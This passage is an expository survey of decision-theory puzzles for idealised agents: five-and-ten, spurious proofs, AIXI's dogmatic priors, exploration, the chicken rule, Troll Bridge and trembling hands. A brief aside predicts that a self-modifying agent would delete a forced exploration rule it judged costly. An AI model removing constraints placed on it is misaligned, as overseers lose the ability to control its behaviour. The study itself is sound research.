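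In that post's main example, a second program supplies the agent with proofs. The agent checks each proof and acts only on valid ones. But the supplier searches only for a proof that the worse action is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10, even though it never accepts an invalid proof.

### What a halting oracle changes

In another reply under Garrabrant's post, a commenter argues that his first problem disappears for an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops, and therefore whether any given statement has a proof. The commenter cites an older post, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, in which an agent lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome" and picks the action with the best listed outcome.

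In the five-and-ten problem, "if I take the ten, I get 10" follows from the program of the universe, so it is always on the list. No outcome is better than 10, so the agent must pick an action listed with 10. If it picked the five, it would get 5, and the formal system would have proved something false. So as long as the system proves only truths, the agent takes the ten. A commenter notes that the list may still include "if I take the five, I get 10", which is true because the agent doesn't take the five. This spurious statement is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome.

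The order in which an agent considers outcomes can have the same effect. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent has an oracle but records only the first payoff it finds to be provable for each action. It takes the five if it checks 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten, but it takes the ten if it checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best action in every problem.

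In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein find that such a best-first search can still fail when an agent uses it to evaluate another program's options. Suppose the other program can take actions worth 3, 2 and 1 but always takes the one worth 1. It provably never takes the action worth 2, so "if it takes the action worth 2, the outcome is 3" is true and provable. If the search checks the action worth 2 before the action worth 3, it wrongly recommends the action worth 2.

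The reply attributes the first problem to the approximation, not to what is being approximated. That is fair when the true consequences of every action are provable, because an oracle can then find them without the agent taking the action. It does not help the driver, who cannot prove what the weather on the pass will be. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their method works only if there is a proof that an action leads to a good outcome, which is a problem in environments that involve chance. An agent that uses expected utility instead must again condition on an event of probability zero.

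### A prior that threatens ruin

A Bayesian agent can keep a false estimate of an untaken action even if it doesn't predict its own actions. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but theorists have used it as a standard of ideal learning.

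Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the wrong prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour. Let π be a rule that a computer can carry out, and let ξ be an ordinary prior mixture of all the environments. They define another environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever. They then combine the two into a new prior:

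ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The number ε is small and positive. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, so the agent in effect gives ν a probability of 1/(1+ε) and ξ a probability of ε/(1+ε). Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent can play either of two slot machines, one that pays 0.3 per round on average and one that pays 0.9. The rule π is to always play the first machine. The agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in ν, where playing the second machine even once would ruin the agent. While it plays the first machine, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so every payout fits both equally well, and after a million rounds the agent is still about 99% sure of ν.

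Deviating is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099. Following π is worth about 0.3, so the agent stays with the worse machine and forgoes 0.6 per round on average. It would stay even if the first machine yielded only 0.02. It deviates only when the expected value of following π falls to about ε, because deviating then gives up little expected value.

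AIXI's other beliefs can be very accurate in the meantime. Hutter had earlier proved that its estimate of the value of its own behaviour converges to the true value. It learns to predict the parts of the world it sees, but not necessarily what would happen if it acted differently. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, it may get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

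The result extends beyond AIXI. Leike and Hutter note that most Bayesian agents are vulnerable if someone can choose their priors freely. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the mixture ξ. The adapted prior gives each environment in the set much less weight than a copy of it that punishes any deviation from π.

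One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It learns to predict sequences correctly because threats about the later future do not deter it. Bayesian agents also come to act optimally if they consider only environments in which they can always get from any state to any other, and if they look further and further ahead as time goes on. Such agents give no weight to an environment like ν, where there is no way back. The problem remains in the general case. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally, though it adds that exploration can ease the problem.

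### Where the three failures differ

All three agents have accurate beliefs about what they observe. The market prices the five correctly, the proof searcher proves only true statements, and AIXI predicts its rewards well. Each also chooses the action it estimates to be best. Its only error is about the action it does not take, and more experience with its usual action does not correct that error.

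The market and AIXI can keep a false estimate because they lack the evidence that would correct it. If the agent took the ten even once, the rich trader would lose its bets on the ten. If AIXI played the second machine and received any reward above 0, it would rule out ν at once, because ν allows no such reward after a deviation. The proof searcher's choice, by contrast, makes the spurious statement true, so there is no false belief for evidence to correct.

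AIXI also differs from the other two in never conditioning on its own action. Its environments take actions as inputs, so P(A=a) never appears in a denominator. The loop can therefore persist even in an agent that avoids conditional expected utility and so never encounters 0/0.

AIXI has seen no evidence against ν, and it would be right to avoid the second machine if ν is the true environment. By contrast, the market's estimate for taking the ten contradicts the payoff rule that defines the problem.

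These results show that certain agents get stuck, but not how often a typical agent would, because the theorists chose the rich trader, the search order and the prior to cause trouble. Under Garrabrant's post, a commenter asked whether the rich trader represents the real difficulty. Someone replied that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to something like a worst case. The replier expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but calls this a difficult question. They cite as part of the reason the "malignancy of the universal prior", the worry that a prior over all programs gives weight to some that would deliberately mislead whoever relies on it.

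Leike and Hutter regard their dogmatic priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe environments. Environments with shorter programs get more weight. Requiring that programs from a standard language translate into the chosen language with little extra length would not by itself exclude the dogmatic language. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs at most 7 extra bits to run a standard program.

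A less extreme error can also persist, as long as the action looks worse than the alternative. One icy morning was enough to cause such an error for the driver, and there was a one-in-ten chance of that happening on her first trip.

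## Does taking every action occasionally solve the problem?

After one icy trip, the driver rates the pass at −8. Two dry trips would raise her average to (−8 + 12 + 12) / 3, or about 5.3, which is higher than the main road's 5. If she took the pass on one journey in a hundred whatever her estimate, she would need about 200 journeys on average to make two more trips over it, and there is an 81% chance that both would be dry. These trips would be exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it or to keep its probability above zero.

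### How a program can surprise itself

A deterministic program has no dice to roll, but it can use its own predictions instead. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an exploring agent for the five-and-ten problem. It goes through four rules in order, where ε is a small positive number:

1. If the market's probability that the agent takes the five is below ε, take the five.
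2. If the market's probability that the agent takes the ten is below ε, take the ten.
3. If the expected payoff conditional on taking the five is higher than the one conditional on taking the ten, take the five.
4. Otherwise, take the ten.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a share in "the agent takes the five" costs half a cent. Rule 1 makes the agent take the five, so anyone who bought the share receives a dollar. Traders who notice this push the price up to about one cent, where they can no longer tell whether the agent will take the five. In *What Would I Do*, Garrabrant presents this as a general way for a program to produce pseudorandomness, by predicting what it will do and then doing the opposite.

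Rule 2 makes the agent take the ten about once in a hundred rounds. Each time, the rich trader that kept the agent taking the five loses its bets on the ten instead of getting its money back. Eventually the trader has too little money left to keep the estimate for the ten low, and the agent takes the ten in nearly every round. The agent then averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 per round. Garrabrant claims only that the share of rounds in which the agent takes the five keeps returning to about ε or less. The share need not stay there, and the agent might take the five many times in a row.

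Exploration also limits numerical errors. If every action has a probability of at least 0.01, dividing by that probability magnifies an error by a factor of at most 100. Exploration can correct a misleading conditional expected utility too. The agent that went right only when a cosmic ray had damaged it valued the right-hand path at −10. If it explores that path on one journey in a hundred, it is almost always undamaged when it goes right, so the conditional expected utility rises to almost exactly 10.

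### The chicken rule

The chicken rule is the counterpart of exploration for an agent that searches for proofs. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Vladimir Nesov originally worded the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds an agent around this rule. The agent first applies the chicken rule to every action. Then, for each action, it looks for a provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If it finds one for every action, it takes the action with the highest payoff. Otherwise, it gives up.

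In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove "if I take the ten, I get 10" from the program of the universe. Suppose it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0". Together, these statements imply that it does not take the ten, so the chicken rule would make it take the ten, and its formal system would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot contain the spurious proof, and the agent takes the ten. The post uses the same argument to show that the agent takes one box and gets the million in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own program.

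If the formal system proves only truths, the chicken rule is never triggered, so it never makes the agent take a bad action. The agent cannot prove that its system proves only truths, so it cannot rule out any action by proof. Exploration, by contrast, bankrupts the rich trader only if the agent actually explores.

The two are still close relatives. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, connects them through a chain of four rules:

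- take an action if you can prove that you won't;
- take it if its probability is zero;
- take it if its probability is below ε;
- take it at random with probability ε.

### Traps and rarer exploration

An agent that tries every action will try some whose consequences it cannot undo. If it takes such an action with a probability of 0.001 at each decision, it has a 37% chance of avoiding the action for 1,000 decisions and a 0.005% chance of avoiding it for 10,000. *Musings on Exploration* gives three examples of actions that no agent should explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. If the agent only imagined a chance of taking these actions by mistake, and never took them, it would avoid the danger but gain no experience of their consequences.

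An agent could lose less through exploration by exploring less often over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, looks for a schedule that meets two conditions. The chance of exploring must shrink towards zero, so that the agent eventually acts well almost all the time. But the chances must also add up to infinity over all rounds, so that a trader who keeps making the same false bet loses without limit.

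An exploration chance of 1/2ⁿ in round n shrinks too fast. These chances add up to 1, so the agent explores about once in total, and a rich enough trader can absorb the loss. A chance of 1/n is better, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though only to about 14 in the first million rounds. This schedule still fails if the important choices come in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the chance of exploring in the kth of these rounds is only 1/2ᵏ. A trader who makes false bets only in those rounds again loses a limited amount.

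To fix this, the agent can assign a positive weight p(X) to each set X of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If round n is the kth member of X, this adds p(X)/k to the chance of exploring in round n. The expected number of explorations is then infinite within every such infinite set, while the total chance of exploring in round n still goes to zero as n grows.

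This guarantee may be of little use over any realistic period. If the powers of two have a weight of 0.001, the expected number of explorations from their share alone reaches one only after about 10⁴³⁴ important rounds. Feedback can also be slow, and according to *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*, traders who enforce the schedule could then run up unlimited debts while waiting to find out whether the agent explored. According to a later addition, this difficulty disappears if the delay has a computable limit.

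Rarer exploration does not solve the problem of traps. Suppose the agent explores a trap with probability 1/n in each round n from the second onwards. Its chance of avoiding the trap for N rounds is 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. If the probability is instead 1/2ⁿ, the agent has a 58% chance of never entering the trap, but it explores too little to bankrupt the rich trader. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges the conflict between the need to take every action infinitely often and the need never to take an action that destroys all value.

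### Learning from simpler copies

The agent may be able to leave most of the exploring to simpler versions of itself. Garrabrant's agents form a sequence, each with a more developed market than the last. When an agent evaluates an action it would not normally take, it has data on what happened when earlier agents in the sequence tried that action.

A commenter under *Musings on Exploration* thinks that learning from other agents makes exploration useful even for a choice that an agent faces only once. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same choice between two banknotes and see how the payoff depends on the action. Any agent could still explore its way into disaster, but few would. The reply is that the standard design still requires infinitely many explorations over all time, so learning from others does not make the agents explore less.

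Simulation works well for the banknotes because the agent can run the program that determines the payoff. A driver who simulates a simpler driver learns nothing about ice on the pass unless she already has a good model of the weather. But if the world follows simple rules, an agent with a good model of it can often predict the results of an action nobody has tried. A commenter under *What Would I Do* makes this point and adds that, without assuming such rules, an agent has to fail sometimes in order to learn.

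The copies also need to have taken the action. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme in which traders forecast the consequences of every action open to an agent, but the market scores only their forecasts for actions that earlier agents took. He thinks the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", since a trader can make false forecasts about an action that isn't taken without losing anything.

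### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

Garrabrant sees a larger problem than traps. An action's consequences may depend on whether an exploring agent takes it because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. In particular, the rule may affect how well others can predict the action.

He illustrates this with a variant of the five-and-ten problem. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's payoff is the value of the bill it takes plus 100 × P(A=5), where P(A=5) is the market's own probability that the agent takes the five. The agent thus gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one for being predicted to take the five. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

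| What the agent usually does | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five, so P(A=5) = 0.99 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes the ten, so P(A=5) = 0.01 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The market's prediction can't depend on whether the agent will explore in a given round, so it is the same whichever bill the agent takes. An agent that usually takes the five therefore gets 5 more when it occasionally takes the ten, and it learns to take the ten. The market then predicts the ten, and the payoff falls to 11. From then on, the agent gets only 6 when it explores by taking the five, so it keeps taking the ten and forgoes a payoff of about 104.

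This is essentially Newcomb's problem, and the agent acts as CDT recommends even though it ranks actions by conditional expected utility. Someone who accepts CDT will see no mistake, but a defender of EDT will object that exploration has removed the link between action and prediction, which should have determined the choice. In the cosmic-ray case, exploration helped by removing the link between going right and being damaged.

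Exploration can also undermine cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant considers an exploring agent whose opponent is about as powerful and tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and work out better for it than cooperating, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection, but the agent treats this change as unrelated to its own choices.

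Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards, when those programs estimate the value of each action. Such a program can settle on a way of behaving only if every action it takes is optimal given that it behaves that way. "Always take the five" fails this condition in Garrabrant's example, because an agent that everyone expects to take the five would get 5 more by taking the ten.

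### Exploring early

The agent in Garrabrant's example never finds out what happens when it takes the five after the market predicted that it would. *Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore on a schedule that others can predict. A predictor who foresaw every exploration would give the agent 5 + 100 = 105 when it explored taking the five and only 10 when it explored taking the ten, so the agent would learn to take the five. But if the agent's own market can also predict the schedule, it predicts with certainty which action the agent will take, and the conditional value of the other action may again be undefined.

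Early exploration tries to avoid this by having the agent decide with an early stage of its market. At that stage, the agent's explorations still look random to it, while a predictor with more computing time can foresee them. But an early market is less intelligent, so *Predictable Exploration* uses it only to choose a policy, a rule for how to respond to the later market's findings.

Policies may also help in games, where others can exploit an agent that predictably cooperates. The agent could instead explore the policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. According to the post, a shrewd opponent could still take advantage of this. The post also leaves open how early the agent can decide without relying on a poorly informed market.

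By the time the later market has developed, the early market's choice is known, so the untaken action again has a probability of zero. A simple test environment isolates this difficulty. The agent reports a probability distribution over the utility of each action. The environment then usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. The agent starts with a prior that correctly describes its own behaviour, including the exploration. It also receives an observation from which it can infer whether it is exploring this time. To do well, it needs high utility and an accurate distribution for the action that the environment carries out.

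Suppose there are two actions and ε is 0.02. The prior gives the untaken action a probability of 0.01, so an agent that relies only on the prior can evaluate both actions. But it ignores the observation, which may also contain useful information about the world. If the agent uses the observation, it learns that it is not exploring, so the probability of the untaken action drops from 0.01 to zero and that action's conditional value becomes 0/0. The environment was offered as a test for theories of counterfactuals, without an agent that uses the observation well.

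### A troll that punishes exploration

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can stay on its side of a bridge for a utility of 0.5 or try to cross. Crossing safely is worth 1. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose an agent that learns only from experience initially expects 0.3 from crossing. It crosses only when it explores, gets 0 each time and lowers its estimate further. It therefore keeps choosing not to cross, which gets it 0.5, although it would get 1 if it crossed by choice. An agent that initially expects 0.9 crosses by choice, gets 1 and continues to cross.

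An agent that can reason about its own program may refuse to cross the bridge, no matter what it initially expects. *Troll Bridge* derives this from Löb's theorem, much as Demski and Garrabrant derive the spurious proof about the ten. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge".

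1. Suppose P is provable and the agent has found the proof. It then expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying.
2. The agent will therefore not cross by choice. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, or its formal system must contradict itself.
3. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true.
4. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.
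5. The agent finds the proof and refuses to cross.

This agent does not weigh the risk of an explosion against the benefit of crossing. *Troll Bridge* uses payoffs of 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying and −10 for an explosion, and notes that a closely related agent would refuse to cross even if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001. *Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the argument.

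*Passing Troll Bridge* describes a modified market that may avoid this outcome. In the standard design, a trader can bet as much as it likes on a proven statement, because the bet can't lose. The modified market limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell at a time, so another trader with enough money can keep the estimate for crossing high despite a proof that crossing is bad. Step 2 then fails, because the agent would cross by choice. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls this solution "horribly hacky", and the argument that it works relies on an unproved conjecture about when gamblers go broke.

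The same post casts doubt on Garrabrant's proof that an agent without exploration can get stuck on the five. Once a proof appears that the ten pays 10, a poor trader can bet an enormous sum on it and overwhelm the rich trader. The author still strongly suspects that some orders of proofs would lead the agent to take the five. If so, the failure is possible but depends on more than the rich trader's wealth.

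### Is Troll Bridge a fair test?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of learning. Some learning programs deliberately overrate actions they have rarely tried, and others add a bonus for the information an action would provide. A troll could punish crossings made for either reason, or punish a person who crosses out of curiosity. The troll interferes with randomised experiments, which are a major way of learning what causes what. The post concludes that we should not demand the best possible result from an agent in such an environment.

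*Troll Bridge* largely agrees about agents that learn only from experience. It does not object to such an agent avoiding a bridge that has blown up on every attempt. It criticizes the logical agent, which becomes certain that crossing is bad without having observed an explosion.

A commenter considers even this reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have trusted its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can prove that it is consistent. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who must work out what follows from a move in order to judge it. If she assumes that she would make the move only if she had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she will reject the move without examining it.

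The charge of unfairness is a convincing defence of exploration as a way to learn, but it does not remove the objection to the agent's logic. Dropping the chicken rule would not help either, because the spurious proofs it prevents are much more common than trolls.

### Exploring only when it is worthwhile

Suppose the driver has 100 journeys left and thinks it equally likely that the pass is always worth 10 or always worth −8. Trying it once has an expected utility of 1, which is 4 less than taking the main road. But if the pass turns out to be good, she gains 5 on each of the remaining 99 journeys. The chance of this is 50%, so the information is worth 0.5 × 5 × 99 = 247.5. On her last journey, the information would be worth nothing, so trying the pass would lower her expected utility by 4.

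Critics who call exploration a hack accept it in the first situation but object to it in one-off choices, where its only purpose is to keep the denominator of the conditional expected utility from being zero. Garrabrant agrees that the added rule is "pretty awful", but says exploration feels like the best available way to deal with spurious counterfactuals.

*Musings on Exploration* proposes that the agent explore only if it believes that the action is not a trap and that the information is valuable enough to justify exploring. Garrabrant's set-up can't represent this calculation, because it scores each round separately and so leaves out later benefits and lasting harm. The post also predicts that an agent able to change its own program would delete a forced exploration rule, because the agent would estimate that the rule lowers its expected utility. A commenter doubts this, because the agent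 might recognise that it needs the rule to reason about alternatives.

Voluntary exploration does not help AIXI when its prior is dogmatic, because trying the second slot machine never looks worthwhile. *Musings on Exploration* says that forced exploration would solve this problem, but recommends having the agent defer to a human before a possible trap instead. It predicts that a more experienced agent will recognise most traps from indirect evidence, as small nuclear tests reveal the danger of a full arsenal.

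In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski also rejects forced exploration, because an agent that explores everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. His agent would always take the action it estimates to be best, counting the value of information. He hopes to prove that such an agent learns enough if it is confident that there are no traps, or that only a belief in traps can stop it from exploring enough.

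Demski answers Troll Bridge by no longer computing an action's value from its conditional expected utility, while still requiring the two to agree in real situations. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. Its conditional expected utility for crossing would fall, but its separate estimate of how good the outcome would be if it crossed could remain high, so it would cross by choice and the troll would not blow up the bridge. This breaks step 2 of the argument, so the agent never finds the proof and both values can remain high. Demski had not yet found a rule for forming such estimates. One option he considered, a new kind of conditional bet, would probably still need the chicken rule.

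## Can an action of probability zero be given a value?

An exploring agent keeps P(A=a) above zero by sometimes taking the action, and it bears the consequences when it does. Some theorists have tried to give an action a value without anyone taking it. Game theorists imagine a small chance that a player takes the action by mistake, then shrink that chance to zero. Other theorists change the definition of conditional probability so that it no longer requires division. A few philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have a probability for its own action at all.

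### Trembling hands

In a game, a player's best move often depends on what others would do in positions that never arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Such an equilibrium can include absurd plans for positions that nobody reaches. Suppose a small firm can stay out of a market, for a payoff of 1 to itself and 3 to the established firm. If it enters, the established firm can share the market, for 2 each, or start a price war, for 0 each. If the established firm plans a price war, the small firm stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the established firm never carries out its plan, so the plan doesn't reduce its payoff.

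Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, removed such plans by supposing that players make mistakes. A tremble is a small hypothetical chance of taking an unintended action. In the notation of Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, a player who intends to choose c with probability b(c) actually chooses it with probability

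(1 − η)·b(c) + η(c)

where η(c) is the small positive chance of choosing c by mistake and η is the sum of these chances over all her choices. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each strategy remains a best reply along some sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero. If the small firm enters by mistake with probability e, planning to share the market earns the established firm 2e more than planning a price war. This is true for every positive e, so the price war is ruled out even though the small firm never has to enter.

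Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of the best plan for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about how the game has gone so far. A player therefore needs beliefs even in positions that the equilibrium never reaches. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, explain that the player computes beliefs from the strategies with Bayes' rule in positions the equilibrium can reach. In other positions Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the player uses the limit of beliefs computed from strategies that give every move a positive probability, as those strategies approach the equilibrium.

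Kreps and Wilson claimed that such a belief could always be computed from some alternative set of strategies that reaches the position. Kreps and Ramey showed that this is wrong, because a limit of trembles can leave a player with beliefs that fit no single account of how the others have played.

### An oracle for conditional questions

Jessica Taylor's post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* applies trembles to an embedded agent. An EDT agent that models its whole world must model itself making the same calculation, which leads to an infinite regress. A reflective oracle avoids this. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult it, and its answers are consistent with what those programs then do.

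This is not enough for the five-and-ten problem, because the oracle may give any answer about an event of probability zero. The agent might take the ten and expect something bad from the five, or take the five and expect something bad from the ten. Both outcomes are consistent, but Taylor noticed that the second is extremely unstable, because if the agent had any chance of taking the ten, its estimate for the ten would be exactly right.

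Taylor therefore defines a conditional oracle, which compares two conditional probabilities. The agent asks whether it is more likely to get a payoff of 1, rather than 0, given one action or given the other. A payoff between 0 and 1 can be represented as a chance of getting 1. If W is the event that the payoff is 1, and a and b are the two actions, the oracle compares

P(W and a)·P(b) with P(W and b)·P(a)

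This is the usual comparison of two ratios, with both sides multiplied by the denominators. It avoids dividing by zero, but if P(a) is zero, both sides are zero and the oracle may return either answer.

The agent draws its oracle at random from a distribution, which determines how likely each action is and which answers would be accurate. Each distribution therefore leads to one or more distributions of accurate answers. Taylor calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. For any other distribution, Taylor accepts only limits of the accurate answers for fully mixed distributions that approach it, or mixtures of such limits. A distribution is reflective if it is one of the distributions it leads to under this rule.

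With the payoffs rescaled to 0 for the five and 1 for the ten, the agent takes the ten for the following reasons:

1. Under a fully mixed distribution, some oracles make the agent take the five and others make it take the ten, so both actions have a positive probability.
2. Both conditional probabilities are therefore defined and correct. The agent gets 1 for certain given the ten and never given the five.
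3. An accurate oracle must favour the ten, however unlikely the agent was to take it.
4. Limits and mixtures of distributions that always favour the ten also always favour it.
5. A reflective distribution leads to itself, so it always favours the ten.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution exists for any finite set of programs that always halt. The theorem gives conditions under which a rule that assigns a set of points to each point must assign some point a set that contains it. The resulting agent takes the ten with probability 1 and never explores, and only the hypothetical agents under nearby distributions take the five.

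In the comments, someone suggests adding a version of the chicken rule. Another person replies that this is risky with an oracle, because a program could take an action exactly when the oracle gives it probability zero, which would make both a zero and a nonzero answer wrong.

### A threat with probability zero

The oracle can compare only two actions at a time, so Taylor handles a third action by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part either takes one action or passes control to the second part, which chooses between the other two. Taylor originally wrote that trembles would make this work, but later found a counterexample and added a correction to the post.

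In the counterexample, the first part can stop, for a payoff of 0, or pass control to the second part, which chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 1. The first part should pass control, and the second should choose 1. But both parts consult the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second part is set to choose 1 only with a tiny probability e, and that the first part stops in 60% of those cases but almost never otherwise. The expected payoff is then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 given that the second part is set to choose 1, and almost 0.5 given that it is set to choose 0.5. The second part therefore prefers 0.5, and the first part still passes control because 0.5 is better than 0.

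The chance that the first part stops because the second is set to choose 1 is 0.6e, which goes to zero as e does. In the limit, the agent gets 0.5 for certain although 1 was available. Taylor calls this an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability zero. Letting the oracle choose directly among more than two actions would fix the problem for a single choice, but Taylor still considers it serious for sequences of decisions and for groups of agents that share a payoff.

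Correlated trembles also allow more than one outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If both agents usually cooperate, and one's rare defections coincide with the other's 80% of the time, defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is worth about 2, so both continue to cooperate. But if both usually defect, and one's rare cooperation coincides with the other's defection 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Defecting is worth about 1, so both continue to defect. Taylor leaves open what such agents would do in games in general, and whether a version of Troll Bridge could defeat them.

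### Which mistake?

It is tempting to think that the details of the trembles stop mattering once they have shrunk to zero. However, an action can have more than one possible cause. Suppose an agent could take action a through a harmless slip, with probability e, in which case the action is worth 10. It could also take a because something has corrupted its judgement, with probability ke, in which case the action is worth 0. Then

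E[U | A=a] = (10·e + 0·ke) / (e + ke) = 10/(1+k)

The e cancels, so the value is the same whether e is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. It depends only on k, the ratio of corrupted judgement to slips. The action is worth 10 if k is 0, 5 if k is 1, and 1 if k is 9. An agent whose usual action is worth 5 should switch to a if k is below 1 and avoid it if k is above 1.

The two chances could also shrink at different rates. If a slip has probability e and corruption has probability e², the value is 10/(1+e), which approaches 10 as e shrinks. If a slip has probability e² and corruption has probability e, the value approaches 0. If k alternates between 0 and 9 as e shrinks, the value alternates between 10 and 1 and has no limit.

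If the agent sometimes takes a, k depends on how often each cause is responsible, and the agent could in principle measure it, but if the agent never takes a, there is nothing to measure. A theorist who wants to know what a would lead to when chosen deliberately might set k to 0, but this assumes that corrupted judgement is irrelevant, which the limit does not show.

The ordinary five-and-ten problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes. The payoff is the same whether the agent takes that bill through a slip or through corrupted judgement, so k makes no difference. In Taylor's counterexample, the payoff also depends on what the first part does when the second is set to choose 1, so the answer depends on which mistakes are assumed.

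Game theorists have disagreed about which mistakes to assume. In one of Blume and Meier's examples, a player can choose between two outcomes herself or let another player choose. One outcome is worth 1 to both players and the other 0. If she chooses wrongly with probability e₁ and he does with probability e₂, making the choice herself is worth 1 − e₁ and letting him choose is worth 1 − e₂. She should let him choose if she thinks she is more likely to err than he is, and trembling-hand perfection allows this when applied to each decision separately.

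Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which the game theorist Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, assumes that players allow for other players' mistakes but not for their own. This gives an odd result when a player is alone and can either take a payoff of 1 now or choose later between 1 and 0. Since she ignores her own future mistakes, she sees nothing wrong with waiting, although waiting gains her nothing and she might choose 0 by mistake.

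Blume and Meier propose that a player should treat her own future mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than mistakes by others. She then chooses for herself in the first example and takes the payoff at once in the second. This assumption is reasonable for these games, but it would be a poor one for an agent that has reason to believe its own judgement is the least reliable part of the situation.

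### Conditional probability without division

A point picked at random on a globe has probability zero of lying exactly on the equator. If it does lie there, it still seems obvious that the chance of its being in the western hemisphere is one half. The ratio formula for conditional probability, however, gives 0/0. Hájek (2003) doubts that the formula is an adequate analysis of conditional probability and argues that conditional probability should be the fundamental concept. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that, on this view, the formula at best happens to agree with conditional probability and at worst sometimes gets it wrong.

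The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed axioms for conditional probabilities that do not come from a ratio. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, use a version for finite sets of possibilities. Apart from an exception described below, the rules are:

- P(A | A) = 1.
- If A and B exclude each other, P(A or B | C) = P(A | C) + P(B | C).
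- P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

They want agents to be able to revise even beliefs held with certainty. In their main example, a faulty chart leads an anaesthetist to believe that a patient has an empty stomach, when he ate an hour before. If she gave the meal probability zero, she could not use the ratio formula to work out what to believe on learning of it. Under the Popper-Rényi axioms, she can already have probabilities conditional on his having eaten.

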